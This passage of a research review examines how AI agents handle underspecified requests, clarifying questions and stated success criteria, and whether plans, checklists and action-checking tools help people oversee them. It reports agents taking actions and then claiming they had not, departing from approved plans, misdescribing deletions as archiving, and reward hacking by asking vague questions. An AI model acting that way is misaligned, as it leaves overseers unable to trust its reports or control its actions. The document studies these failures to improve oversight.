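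A request about one nodule is also much narrower than a rubric. In another test, a single question about the nodule almost eliminated mentions of the second finding, but with three questions Haiku gave longer answers and reported the finding 88% of the time. The two OpenAI models still never reported it. A broad list may therefore narrow some models' attention less than a short one. The cases were artificial, and other models judged the replies. Shin also didn't test rubrics or creative work, where the concern would be a less original story rather than a missed diagnosis.

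A second look without the narrow instruction helped a lot. Shin gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 GPT-4o-mini's reports on 24 cases, along with the original descriptions, and asked it to flag any critical omission. It caught all 24 missing findings and raised a false alarm in 3 of 24 cases that had no second finding. An AI choosing essays for the magazine could likewise apply its criteria, then reread the three winners without them and tell the teacher about anything she would want to know, such as that one essay describes a classmate's illness.

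## When clarifying questions are worth their cost

When a rubric leaves something out, the person who requested the work can often supply it. To get it, an AI has to notice the gap, decide whether it matters enough to interrupt someone, and ask a question they can answer. The agent tidying the photo library might never notice that nobody mentioned duplicates. It might notice and delete them without asking. Or it might ask the owner for her "retention policy" when she doesn't have one.

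### Noticing that something is missing

Research agents score much lower when a question leaves out details. Wen and colleagues scored each report against the original, complete question. Removing or blurring every kind of detail lowered scores by 26% to 65%, depending on the agent and the test. Removing technical terms or limits on scope usually lowered scores significantly, while removing preferences made less difference.

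One question was about the inhaled drug tranexamic acid for bleeding after a tonsillectomy. Without the mention of surgery, an agent called DR Tulu wrote mainly about people coughing up blood, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. Another question, about how methotrexate works in moderate-to-severe eczema, lost the words about severity, but DR Tulu covered severe cases anyway and kept its perfect score. An agent that asked about every missing detail would have asked about severity there without improving its score.

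The agents' citations supported their claims about as often as before, so a report on the wrong question looks as well sourced as one on the right question, and the reader gets little warning of the mistake.

The table shows what the agents did on one of the three tests when all the details were missing.

| Agent | Fall in score | Asked | Stated an assumption | Showed no sign of noticing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
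| DR Tulu | 63% | 0.2% | 12.6% | 87.2% |
| GPT-5.4 with search tools | 65% | 18.1% | 7.6% | 74.3% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 60% | 1.2% | 6.0% | 92.8% |

On another test, DR Tulu stated an assumption in 51% of runs but asked a clarifying question in only 1%, possibly because it doesn't support multi-turn conversations.

Scores usually fell more for reports that stated an assumption than for reports by agents that hadn't noticed a gap. Wen and colleagues suggest that agents notice the gap mainly when it is large, and a large gap lowers the score whatever the agent does, so the difference doesn't show that stating assumptions does harm. The scores also leave out any correction the person makes after reading the assumption.

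### Seeing a problem and going ahead

An agent can also carry on after finding a good reason to stop. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 263 pairs of tasks in simulated software environments, such as travel booking systems. In one task of each pair, the agent should do the work. The other task differs by a single change to the instructions, data or tools that makes going ahead a mistake, so the agent should refuse or ask. An agent passes a pair only if it gets both tasks right, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

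Gemini 3.1 Pro did best of the 17 models, passing 59.5% of the pairs, and Claude Opus 4.7 passed 59.4%. Gemini acted in 90.5% of the cases where it should have and held back in 65.4% of the cases where it shouldn't have acted. Opus was more cautious, acting in 76.5% of the first kind of case and holding back in 79.0% of the second. Most models leaned towards acting, and the average rates were 80.6% for correctly acting and 59.1% for correctly holding back. Ambiguous instructions were among the harder cases, and no model passed more than 53.3% of those pairs.

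These agents held back about equally often whether or not a mistake could do lasting damage, though an agent following the rule for when to ask would hold back more readily when it could. On the tasks where they should have held back, they did so in 63% of responses when the task involved changing something, such as sending an email, and in 62% when it only involved reporting information.

In some tasks, the warning signs appeared only during the work. In 74% of the failures on those tasks, the problem had already appeared in a tool's output. Seven models cancelled a customer's flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. In 2.6% of all cases where agents should have held back, they took the action and then claimed they hadn't.

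Liu and colleagues count refusing and asking as equally good, so an agent that declines to tidy the photo library gets the same credit as one that asks about the duplicates. The models tested are also a few months old, and newer ones may not do better. In the experiment, later Claude and Gemini models held back more reliably than earlier ones, but later GPT-5 and DeepSeek models were better at doing tasks and worse at holding back.

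### Unsure of the task or unsure of the request

Whether an agent needs to ask depends on why it is unsure, which its overall confidence doesn't show. If an agent shopping for a shirt is unsure because twenty shirts look alike, it should check more carefully. If it is unsure because the whole request was "find me a shirt", it should ask about size and colour.

*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* has the agent report two numbers at each step: its confidence in the next action and its estimate of how incomplete the request is, from 0 (fully specified) to 1 (missing critical details). If the second number reaches a set threshold, the software makes the agent ask a clarifying question. The method needs only a prompt, so it works with commercial models that outsiders can't retrain.

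The experiment used simulated shopping and household tasks, half of them with details removed. Its main measure combines precision, the share of the tasks the agent asked about that really were incomplete, with recall, the share of incomplete tasks it asked about:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Across five models, F1 on the household tasks was 73% higher with two numbers than with a single confidence score, and 36% higher than with a method that also let the agent see its earlier confidence scores.

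A test in which half the requests are incomplete may make asking look more useful than it is in practice. Suppose an agent asks a question on 80% of incomplete requests and 40% of complete ones. If 50 of 100 requests are incomplete, it asks 60 questions, of which 40 are needed. If only 10 are incomplete, it asks 44, of which 8 are needed. The agent's judgment is the same in both cases, but users in the second case would probably find its questions a nuisance.

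### Which gaps matter in software

Programming is a good place to measure the value of clarifying questions, because tests show whether the agent solved the problem. In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) had GPT-5 rewrite each of 500 real reports of software problems three times, leaving out different kinds of information. On a sample of 700 shortened reports, an agent's success rate fell from 43.8% to 23.7%.

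The researchers then used Shapley values, which divide credit among factors that work in combination, to estimate how much each kind of information contributed. Information about the error itself, such as an error message, accounted for 34% of the total, guidance on how to write the fix for 18%, and software versions and settings for 16%. A description of what the program should do accounted for only about 10%, although reports often leave it out. The margins of error overlap, so this order is only a rough guide.

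The description of what the program should do is the closest of these to a success criterion. Its low share doesn't necessarily count against asking what good looks like in tasks such as judging essays, where an agent can't infer a teacher's taste the way it can often infer a program's correct behaviour from the code or the error.

The person also has to be able to answer the question. The researchers counted a question as answerable if the shortened report lacked the answer and the full report contained it. People could answer questions about things they could see or do, such as "Which Python version?" or a request to run a test and share the output. They were less likely to be able to answer "What is the optimal version?" or a question about the program's internal workings. Asking more questions didn't reliably help, and a smaller share of them were answerable.

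Vijayvargiya and colleagues used these findings to train CLARITI, an 8-billion-parameter model that only writes questions. Its reward is the average of four scores, which measure whether:

- the report already contains the answer;
- the questions are generic or repetitive;
- the full report answers them;
- they seek the kinds of information that matter most.

A question that scores badly on either of the first two measures gets no credit for the later ones. Otherwise the model could get credit for answerability by asking for things the person had already said.

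They tested the questions on 250 shortened reports, with the same programming agent doing the work each time.

| Who asked | Questions per report | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 22.4% |
| GPT-5 nano | 5.2 | 29.6% |
| GPT-5 | 5.1 | 35.6% |
| CLARITI | 3.0 | 36.8% |
| Nobody, with the full report | 0 | 41.6% |

CLARITI's questions recovered three-quarters of the performance the agent lost by working from a shortened report. Each question added about 4.8 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for each of GPT-5's. The two models' overall results were about equal, differing by 1.2 points, or only three problems.

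In one case, a user complained of unwanted spaces in a PDF. GPT-5 asked for a small sample project and an intermediate file, and asked whether the file contained explicit or stretchable spaces. CLARITI asked for screenshots of the correct and incorrect output, which almost anyone could provide. In another case, GPT-5 asked only questions that the full report couldn't answer, and CLARITI asked none.

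Without the reward for answerable questions, the agent solved 24.4% of the problems, hardly more than when it asked no questions. The researchers attribute this to useless exchanges cluttering the information the agent works from. But the share of answerable questions fell only from 37.3% to 34.1%, which seems too little to explain a 12-point drop in the solve rate. The low share may also make the questions look worse than they were, because a real user could know things they hadn't put in the report.

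### Rewarding a question for its answer

CLARITI's training rewards features that good questions tend to have. CIGAsk, a method from Li, Wu and Meng's *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026), more directly rewards a question according to how much the reply helps. The paper's main test, PACIFIC, consists of questions about financial tables. In one, the user asks for a company's operating loss carryforward (past losses it can set against future tax) without saying which year. The table covers 2018 and 2019, and the user wants the 2019 figure, 73,260.

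The model first trains on about 1,300 example conversations. It then makes five attempts at each question. At each turn it can think, ask the user a question or give its final answer, and it can ask up to three times. GPT-4o plays the user and has access to the year the user means.

After each reply, a fixed copy of the model estimates how likely the correct answer is, once with the reply and once with the reply deleted. The information gain is:

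gain = log P(correct answer, with the reply) − log P(correct answer, without the reply)

Suppose the model asks which period the user means, and the reply "2019" raises the probability of 73,260 from 0.2 to 0.8. The gain is log(0.8 ÷ 0.2), or about 1.39. CIGAsk multiplies this by 0.3, which gives a reward of 0.42. If the model had asked for "more context" and the user had repeated the question, the probability would have stayed at 0.2 and the reward would have been zero.

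This can't teach a model that never asks, because there is no reply to score. CIGAsk therefore adds a reward that depends on whether people labelled the question ambiguous.

| Question | The model asks | The model doesn't ask |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Clear | −0.3 | 0 |

The final answer earns up to 1 more, depending on how closely it matches the correct one. Asking about the year and then answering correctly earns 1 + 0.42 + 0.3 = 1.72. Guessing the year earns −0.3 if the guess is wrong and 0.7 if it is right. On a clear question, answering at once earns 1, and asking a needless question first reduces that by 0.3, to 0.7. These totals are illustrative, because the training procedure rescales the reward for replies separately from the other rewards.

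Removing each reward in turn shows what it contributes. The last column shows, on a scale from 0 to 1, how closely the final answers matched the correct ones.

| Rewards used, besides the one for the answer | Asked when ambiguous | Asked when clear | Match with the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 87.3% | 26.0% | 0.795 |
| Only the gain from the reply | 17.1% | 3.6% | 0.736 |
| Only the reward for when to ask | 76.3% | 16.7% | 0.744 |
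| Neither | 8.7% | 3.5% | 0.683 |

Without the reward for when to ask, the model seldom asked, and its attempts to ask failed about twice as often. In a typical failure, it wrote the user's reply itself or restated the request without asking anything. When the model in training, rather than the fixed copy, estimated the gain, the match with the correct answer fell to 0.607, perhaps because the model's estimates shifted as it learned.

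Instructions alone didn't work for this 7-billion-parameter model. Before any training, it scored 0.312 when it answered directly and 0.177 when it always had to ask a clarifying question first. When it could choose, it asked for clarification on 41% of the clear questions and only 33% of the ambiguous ones.

CIGAsk still asks too often. About 16% of the questions in PACIFIC are ambiguous, but at the rates in the table, the model would ask for clarification on roughly 36 of every 100 questions, and about 22 of those would already be clear. It asked less often on two sets of general knowledge questions, about 6% and 9% of the time. The method also needs a correct answer and an ambiguity label for every training question, so it doesn't suit requests that are a matter of taste.

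### Rewarding progress towards the goal

OPEN described each reader with only ten features, so it could calculate a question's expected information gain (how much the answer would reduce its uncertainty on average). But an agent would have to consider every goal a person might have and every reply they might give, which is far too much to calculate.

Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, train a separate model, the clarifier, to approximate it. The clarifier watches an agent handle simulated requests from customers of a shop or an airline, and decides after each tool use whether to ask the customer a question. Its reward for asking is the increase in the log probability of the customer's true goal, averaged over the words that describe the goal. Its reward for staying silent is zero. A pointless question should also get a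 reward of about zero, so this method, unlike CIGAsk, doesn't need labels for ambiguity.

The smallest clarifier had 1.7 billion parameters. The agent completed 15.4% of the tasks without a clarifier and 14.9% with an untrained one, which intervened 4.2 times per task. After training, the clarifier intervened only 1.3 times per task, and success rose to 17.8%. When a judge instead rewarded the clarifier for question quality, success fell to 13.2%, so questions that look good aren't necessarily useful. The gains are small in absolute terms, and the test had only 115 shop tasks and 50 airline tasks. Across five agents, the trained clarifier raised success by 3.7% and added 0.3 steps on average.

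Deng and colleagues made their simulated customer give details only when a question was specific and relevant. They found that if it revealed the goal in reply to any vague question, the clarifier learned to ask vague questions, a form of reward hacking. Real people are often more generous, and would answer "anything else I should know?" with what the agent needed.

### What Claude Code does in practice

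Claude asks more often when the work is harder. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) reports that Claude checks in about twice as often on complex tasks as on simple ones, while people interrupt only slightly more often. On the most complex tasks, Claude asked for clarification in 16.4% of turns and people interrupted it in 7.1%, according to the software company Cosmic, which cites Anthropic's February 2026 study of Claude Code.

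Claude's second most common reason for stopping, after offering a choice between approaches, was to gather diagnostic information (21% of stops), according to Darwin AI's *How much freedom do we give AI agents?*. That information may include the error messages that mattered most to Vijayvargiya and colleagues' agent. When people interrupted Claude, 32% did so to supply missing technical context, which suggests that Claude had missed gaps it could have asked about. Another 17% did so because Claude seemed slow or stuck.

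An interruption doesn't always mean the agent should have asked a question first. Anthropic found that new users interrupt Claude in about 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, Anthropic thinks new users approve each step in advance, while experienced users let Claude run and step in when something goes wrong. For experienced users, interrupting can be a normal way to work, and it may take less effort than answering questions beforehand.

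Anthropic trains Claude to pause instead of assuming by putting it in ambiguous situations and reinforcing that choice. The aim is for Claude to distinguish gaps it can fill by looking something up from questions of preference or intent that only the user can settle. In Anthropic's example, a company's expenses system flags a hotel bill for exceeding a limit that Claude doesn't know. Claude could find the limit itself, but it asks whether it should fetch the expenses policy before trying again.

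Anthropic presents the higher rate of check-ins on complex tasks as a sign of this training's effect. That is plausible, but harder tasks also contain more gaps, so any agent that asks questions might ask more of them on those tasks, even without the training. A comparison with a model that hadn't had the training would show how much of the increase comes from it. It would also help to know how many of Claude's questions changed the work, because a count of stops includes needless questions as well as useful ones.

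### Real people

In the experiments with CLARITI, CIGAsk and the clarifier, the simulated user always replies at once. GPT-4o answers CIGAsk's questions with full knowledge of what the user means, and the replies to CLARITI's questions come from the full report. A real person may be in a meeting or may not know the answer. If people answered CLARITI's questions only half the time, and unanswered questions did no harm, the 14-point gain would shrink to about 7. The agent would also have to decide how long to wait for an answer that might not come.

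The human participants in the GATE study coped well with its interviews, but they had signed up for them, whereas an agent's questions can interrupt a user's other work.

Some evidence suggests that people pay less attention to prompts when they face too many. Claude Code normally asks for approval before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that users approve 93% of these requests and over time stop paying close attention to them. Users can nearly always answer a permission request with "yes" in one click, whereas a clarifying question such as "Which year do you mean?" makes them think. But a question that comes with a suggested answer is much closer to a permission request, and people may accept the suggestion with as little attention.

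Anthropic responded with auto mode, in which classifiers check the agent's actions so that people have fewer requests to approve. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* has since announced that this mode will be the standard setting on several of Anthropic's plans. The February figures predate that change, so people may now interrupt Claude at a different rate.

People can also give an answer that isn't really theirs. In Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), 50 professional analysts did a realistic statistical analysis with Claude Code. The researchers randomly chose which option the agent would favour, and the analysts went with that option 86% of the time. Because the choice was random, the analysts' own preferences can't explain why they agreed with the agent so often.

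If a person's answer mostly repeats the AI's own suggestion, the AI has used their time and learned very little. A teacher who is asked "I'd go for three different subjects, is that all right?" may agree without thinking about it. The AI would learn more if it didn't state its preference, though she would need longer to answer.

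## Whether stated criteria help people oversee an AI

One argument for stating criteria is that they make an AI easier to supervise. Someone who approves the criteria without much thought can still compare the finished work with them.

Suppose a company asks an agent to cut its cloud bill, the monthly charge for rented servers and storage. Before changing anything, the agent writes three criteria: the bill falls by at least 20%, the website loads as quickly as before, and no customer data is lost.

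### Three benefits and what they depend on

Stated criteria can expose a misunderstanding before work starts. A manager who needs to save only 10% can say so, and the agent can leave the riskier changes alone. But this works only if somebody reads the criteria. A manager in a hurry might approve them without noticing that "customer data" doesn't cover the research team's results, which the agent then deletes.

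A short list is also easier to check than a long result. The agent may change hundreds of settings, but an engineer could test three criteria in an afternoon. This works only if the list includes what matters. If it doesn't mention recovering from an outage, the agent can save money by removing the standby servers, which do nothing on a normal day. The work would meet all three criteria, and the company would discover the problem only when its main servers failed.

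Finally, a record of the criteria allows a later audit. If the website slows down in March, the company can look up what the agent was supposed to protect. This works only if the agent acted on the criteria it recorded. If the agent listed speed because such lists usually include it, but then chose every change by how much it saved, the record would mislead whoever investigated.

Criteria describe what would count as success, a plan describes what the agent will do, and a scope of autonomy limits what it may do. The plan for the cloud bill might be to move old logs to cheaper storage and switch off test servers at night. The agent could do both and save only 8%, or drop the plan and save 20% safely. Most research on supervising agents concerns plans, so it bears on criteria only indirectly.

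### Approving a whole plan

In Claude Code's widely available Plan Mode, users approve the whole plan before work begins instead of approving each step. Anthropic introduced it because a task can take dozens of actions, and users sometimes tune out repeated requests for permission. Anthropic finds that users tend to want to exercise judgment most on the overall strategy.

Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes plan mode, in which Claude reads files, runs commands to explore the project and writes a plan, but normally can't edit the project's code until the user approves. The user can rewrite the plan in a text editor, tell Claude what to change, or approve it. When approving, the user chooses whether to review each edit or let Claude continue in auto mode, where a classifier checks its actions. xAI, which makes the Grok models, has a similar mode. Its *Plan Mode* recommends using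 the mode for unclear requirements and high-impact changes, and the agent can enter it by itself when a task looks ambiguous.

People seem to examine plans more closely than requests for permission. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents and 3% of its requests for permission. The comparison is rough because most permission requests are probably safe and deserve approval, and users may reject a sound plan after changing their mind.

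An experiment from the same report is better evidence of how little attention people give to single requests. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command came early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more requests. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. The results support asking for fewer approvals, but they don't show whether people would catch a dangerous plan, because the experiment didn't include one.

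Carelessly approving a plan can also do more damage than carelessly approving one command. In auto mode, Claude is encouraged to keep working without stopping to ask clarifying questions, so the user may not look again until the work is finished. If the plan for the cloud bill says "remove unused storage", the agent has to decide what counts as unused. A criterion such as "keep every file that anyone has opened in the past two years" would settle that in advance.

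### Whether agents do what they say

There is little direct evidence on whether models follow criteria they have written, though the small model that Yu and colleagues trained often fell short of its own rubrics. Researchers have studied plans more closely. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026), three open-weight models wrote a plan for each task and then worked with the plan in view but not enforced. A program checked whether the agent had carried out every step in order, allowing extra actions in between. Depending on the model and the set of tasks, agents kept to the plan in 12% to 68% of runs. The table shows the results for web-browsing tasks by plan length.

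| Steps in the plan | DeepSeek-V4 | Qwen3.6 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 3 | 73% | 62% | 70% |
| 4–5 | 39% | 32% | 25% |
| 6–7 | 31% | 18% | 13% |
| 8–10 | 10% | 9% | 13% |
| More than 10 | 6% | 4% | 11% |

Part of this decline comes from the measure, because missing one step counts as failing the whole plan. An agent that followed each step 90% of the time would complete 73% of three-step plans and only 35% of ten-step plans. The actual decline was steeper. Leaving a plan can also be sensible when the agent learns something new, but then the agent hasn't done what a person who approved the plan had agreed to.

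Agents don't always follow plans that developers write for them either. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan et al., 2026) examined 21,120 runs in which agents tried to fix software bugs. The standard instructions told them to find the relevant code, reproduce the bug, fix it and test the fix. GPT-5 mini usually skipped reproducing the bug, and DeepSeek-V3 often left out phases or did them in the wrong order.

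Runs that followed the plan more closely tended to succeed more often. Repeating the plan every five steps reduced violations and improved results, which suggests that agents partly lose track of instructions as the work goes on. Repeating criteria might help in the same way. But a poor plan led to worse results than no plan, so following instructions more closely helps only if the instructions are good.

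An agent's running commentary can be wrong too. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) reports a small study in which the most common error was a mismatch between the action the agent described and the one it carried out. Someone following the cloud agent's summaries could read that it had archived a folder that it had in fact deleted.

Models are also poor at predicting their own behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked nine models (three of them both with and without reasoning) how they would behave in nine evaluations, and compared their predictions with their actual behaviour. One evaluation measured, for each academic subject, how often a model abandons a correct answer when a user objects. Llama 3.3 predicted that it would never do so in any subject, but it sometimes did.

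When models had only a description of the situation, the correlation between their predictions of their own behaviour and what they did averaged 0.04, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match. Seeing the exact test questions raised it to 0.24. The correlation was just as high, at 0.28, when the same models were asked about "capable AI agents in general", so the predictions probably came from general knowledge of AI systems. On evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models also predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general.

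These predictions about behaviour differ from criteria for a task. A criterion stays in the text the model works from, so it can change what the model does next, as the reminders in Liu and colleagues' study did. Still, a company shouldn't treat an agent's statement "I will not delete customer data" as good evidence that it won't.

### Whether people catch the errors

Even if an agent follows its plan exactly, someone has to notice when the plan is wrong. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people AI-written plans and drafts for five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews. Three of the plans contained a planted error: a wrong step, a missing step or irrelevant steps. The drafts followed the plans, so they had the same errors. Participants generally judged the work less accurately when it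 contained an error.

Participants who first had to choose a step and say what the AI must have assumed accepted flawed work least often. Their rate was significantly lower than that of participants who had to imagine a step failing, but not significantly lower than that of participants who got no prompt. A second analysis, which adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, ranked the groups in the opposite order. A mistake in how the researchers coded the answers could produce this reversal, so the study doesn't settle whether asking about assumptions helps.

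*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest test of stated criteria. In a first study, 12 people asked Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that uses a web browser, what a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. In six runs the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it, and only three of the people in those runs noticed. Only two of the 12 noticed that the agent had assumed the family lived outside Washington State, which affected the price.

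The researchers then designed a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the evidence. Each requirement had a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross. Twelve new participants judged finished answers, half with this display and half with the ordinary record of the agent's steps.

| | Ordinary record | Requirements and assumptions |
|---|---|---|
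| Correct verdicts | 73% | 77% |
| Average time when they caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when they accepted a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The list made people faster but barely improved their accuracy. Each percentage covers 48 verdicts, so the difference is two verdicts. The published averages also imply that reviewers caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, and that the two extra correct verdicts came from accepting right answers they would otherwise have rejected. However, their confidence in the wrong answers they accepted did change.

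Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the ticks contributed to this. The researchers prepared the lists by hand but followed the agent's own account, so a requirement got a tick even if the agent was wrong about having met it. In the cloud example, a green tick beside "no customer data is lost" could discourage the engineer from checking the backups. A tick based on an independent test would be more useful.

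The study was small. People saw the lists only after the work was finished, so the study tested whether a list makes a result easier to check, not whether it helps people catch misunderstandings beforehand. Several participants disagreed with the agent's assumptions and wanted to change them, which they could have done if they had seen the assumptions earlier. In the first study, some participants changed their goals after seeing results, so criteria they had approved at the start would have been out of date.

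People can also feel sure without checking the right thing. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants did programming tasks with an agent that sometimes introduced hidden defects. They often missed these defects but were still highly confident, because they had run generic checks or misread the evidence. People could use a specific criterion to decide what to test. But more criteria also mean more to read, and *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), a study of people reviewing agents' plans, points to a trade-off between enough detail to reveal a flaw and more than a reader can take in.

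Records have similar strengths and weaknesses when someone audits the work later. *From Review to Reuse* (2026) compared an ordinary chat with a diagram of the agent's workflow. People with the diagram remembered more of the agent's main steps. The diagram's benefit was clearer when the error was visible in the workflow's structure, such as a missing step, than when the agent had treated a fictional place in a CV as a real European one. Likewise, an auditor of the cloud bill could see from a record that the agent never tested the website's speed, but not that it had mistaken a live database for an old copy.

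A record is more useful if the agent adds to it during the work. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) describes a procedure in which the agent looks for ambiguities before it carries out a plan and asks the user about any unresolved choice with serious consequences. Before it reports back, it reviews tool failures and important changes to the plan, and records what it finds. Executing a plan, using ten tools or working for five minutes triggers a review of the results. An auditor could then see when the agent departed from what the user had approved.

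### Tracing actions back to the request

Another way to supervise an agent is to check each action against what the user asked for. She and colleagues borrowed this idea from provenance analysis, which traces where a piece of data came from and how it was produced. Their system, ProvenanceGuard, examines an action after the agent proposes it and before it happens. It skips actions that only read information, and uses a language model to make three checks on the rest:

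- **The tool** must suit the task. An agent asked to request $30 from Daniel shouldn't use the tool that sends him money.
- **The details** must come from the request or from earlier results. An amount of $300 fails if the user said $30. A payment of $1,700 passes if the user owes two months' rent at $850.
- **The interpretation** must be the only reasonable one. If the request and earlier results support several different actions, the system stops the agent so that it can ask.

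For the third check, the model doesn't see which action the agent proposed, because it might otherwise make up a justification for it.

She and colleagues tested the system with 11 language models on recorded runs from two collections, Agent-SafetyBench and WorkBench. They used only the Agent-SafetyBench cases that test whether an agent acts without information it needs, most of which involve underspecified requests. WorkBench contains a broader mix of office tasks. For comparison, they asked the same models in a single prompt whether the action was misaligned, meaning it departed from what the user wanted.

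| | Single prompt | ProvenanceGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned runs missed, Agent-SafetyBench | 44.3% | 2.1% |
| Misaligned runs missed, WorkBench | 32.4% | 18.7% |
| Sound runs interrupted, Agent-SafetyBench | 10.9% | 14.5% |
| Successful runs interrupted, WorkBench | 31.2% | 13.0% |

The improvement was largest for underspecified requests, where the third check matters most. The rise in needless interruptions on Agent-SafetyBench wasn't statistically significant, but that comparison used only 34 sound runs. If these rates held in everyday use and 10 of 100 runs were misaligned, the system would stop nearly all 10 and also interrupt about 13 of the 90 sound runs.

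ProvenanceGuard and stated criteria catch different mistakes. Suppose the cloud agent wants to delete an old storage volume. ProvenanceGuard might stop it, because moving the volume to cheaper storage would also fit the request. The criterion about customer data would stop it only if somebody checked what the volume contained. Even if every action traced back to the request, the bill might fall by only 5%. ProvenanceGuard would miss this failure because it doesn't measure the final result, but comparing the bill with the 20% criterion would reveal it immediately.

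ProvenanceGuard also has trouble with work such as choosing essays or writing an introduction, because it doesn't check text that the agent is supposed to compose. And it compares each action with the agent's own plan, so an action can pass because it fits a plan based on a misunderstanding of the user. In the experiments, GPT-5 reconstructed these plans from the recorded runs, which may have introduced further errors.

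The two methods could work together. She and colleagues note that their framework can take in other sources of context, such as system instructions. Approved criteria could be another source, and the system would then compare an action with "no customer data is lost" as well as with the request to save money. The researchers didn't test this, and it would still depend on the criteria including what mattered.

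### What a criterion reveals about a model's goals

Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report, from revealed preferences, which their choices show. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applies this distinction to language models. A model's written criterion is a stated preference. It is a claim about what the model will try to achieve, and people can test it against the model's behaviour, but it doesn't show the model's goals directly.

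The company could test the speed criterion on a copy of its website by offering the agent a change that saves an extra 5% but doubles the loading time. If the agent accepts, it may have ignored the criterion or failed to notice the slowdown. Repeating the test with the slowdown stated plainly would help show which. If the agent turns down many such offers, the company has some reason to expect it to protect speed in similar cases.

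The company still wouldn't know whether the agent was trying to keep the website fast or doing what it expected a reviewer to reward. The company could repeat the test with no sign that anyone would review the work, but the agent might recognise that this was also a test. Blandfort and Pawar, who relied on public evaluations, acknowledge that they couldn't detect whether models had recognised that they were being tested.

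A test can show more when the criterion is specific. Almost anything the agent does is compatible with "the website works well," but a company can check whether "pages load in under two seconds" is true. If it is false, the company learns something about either the agent's aims or its competence.
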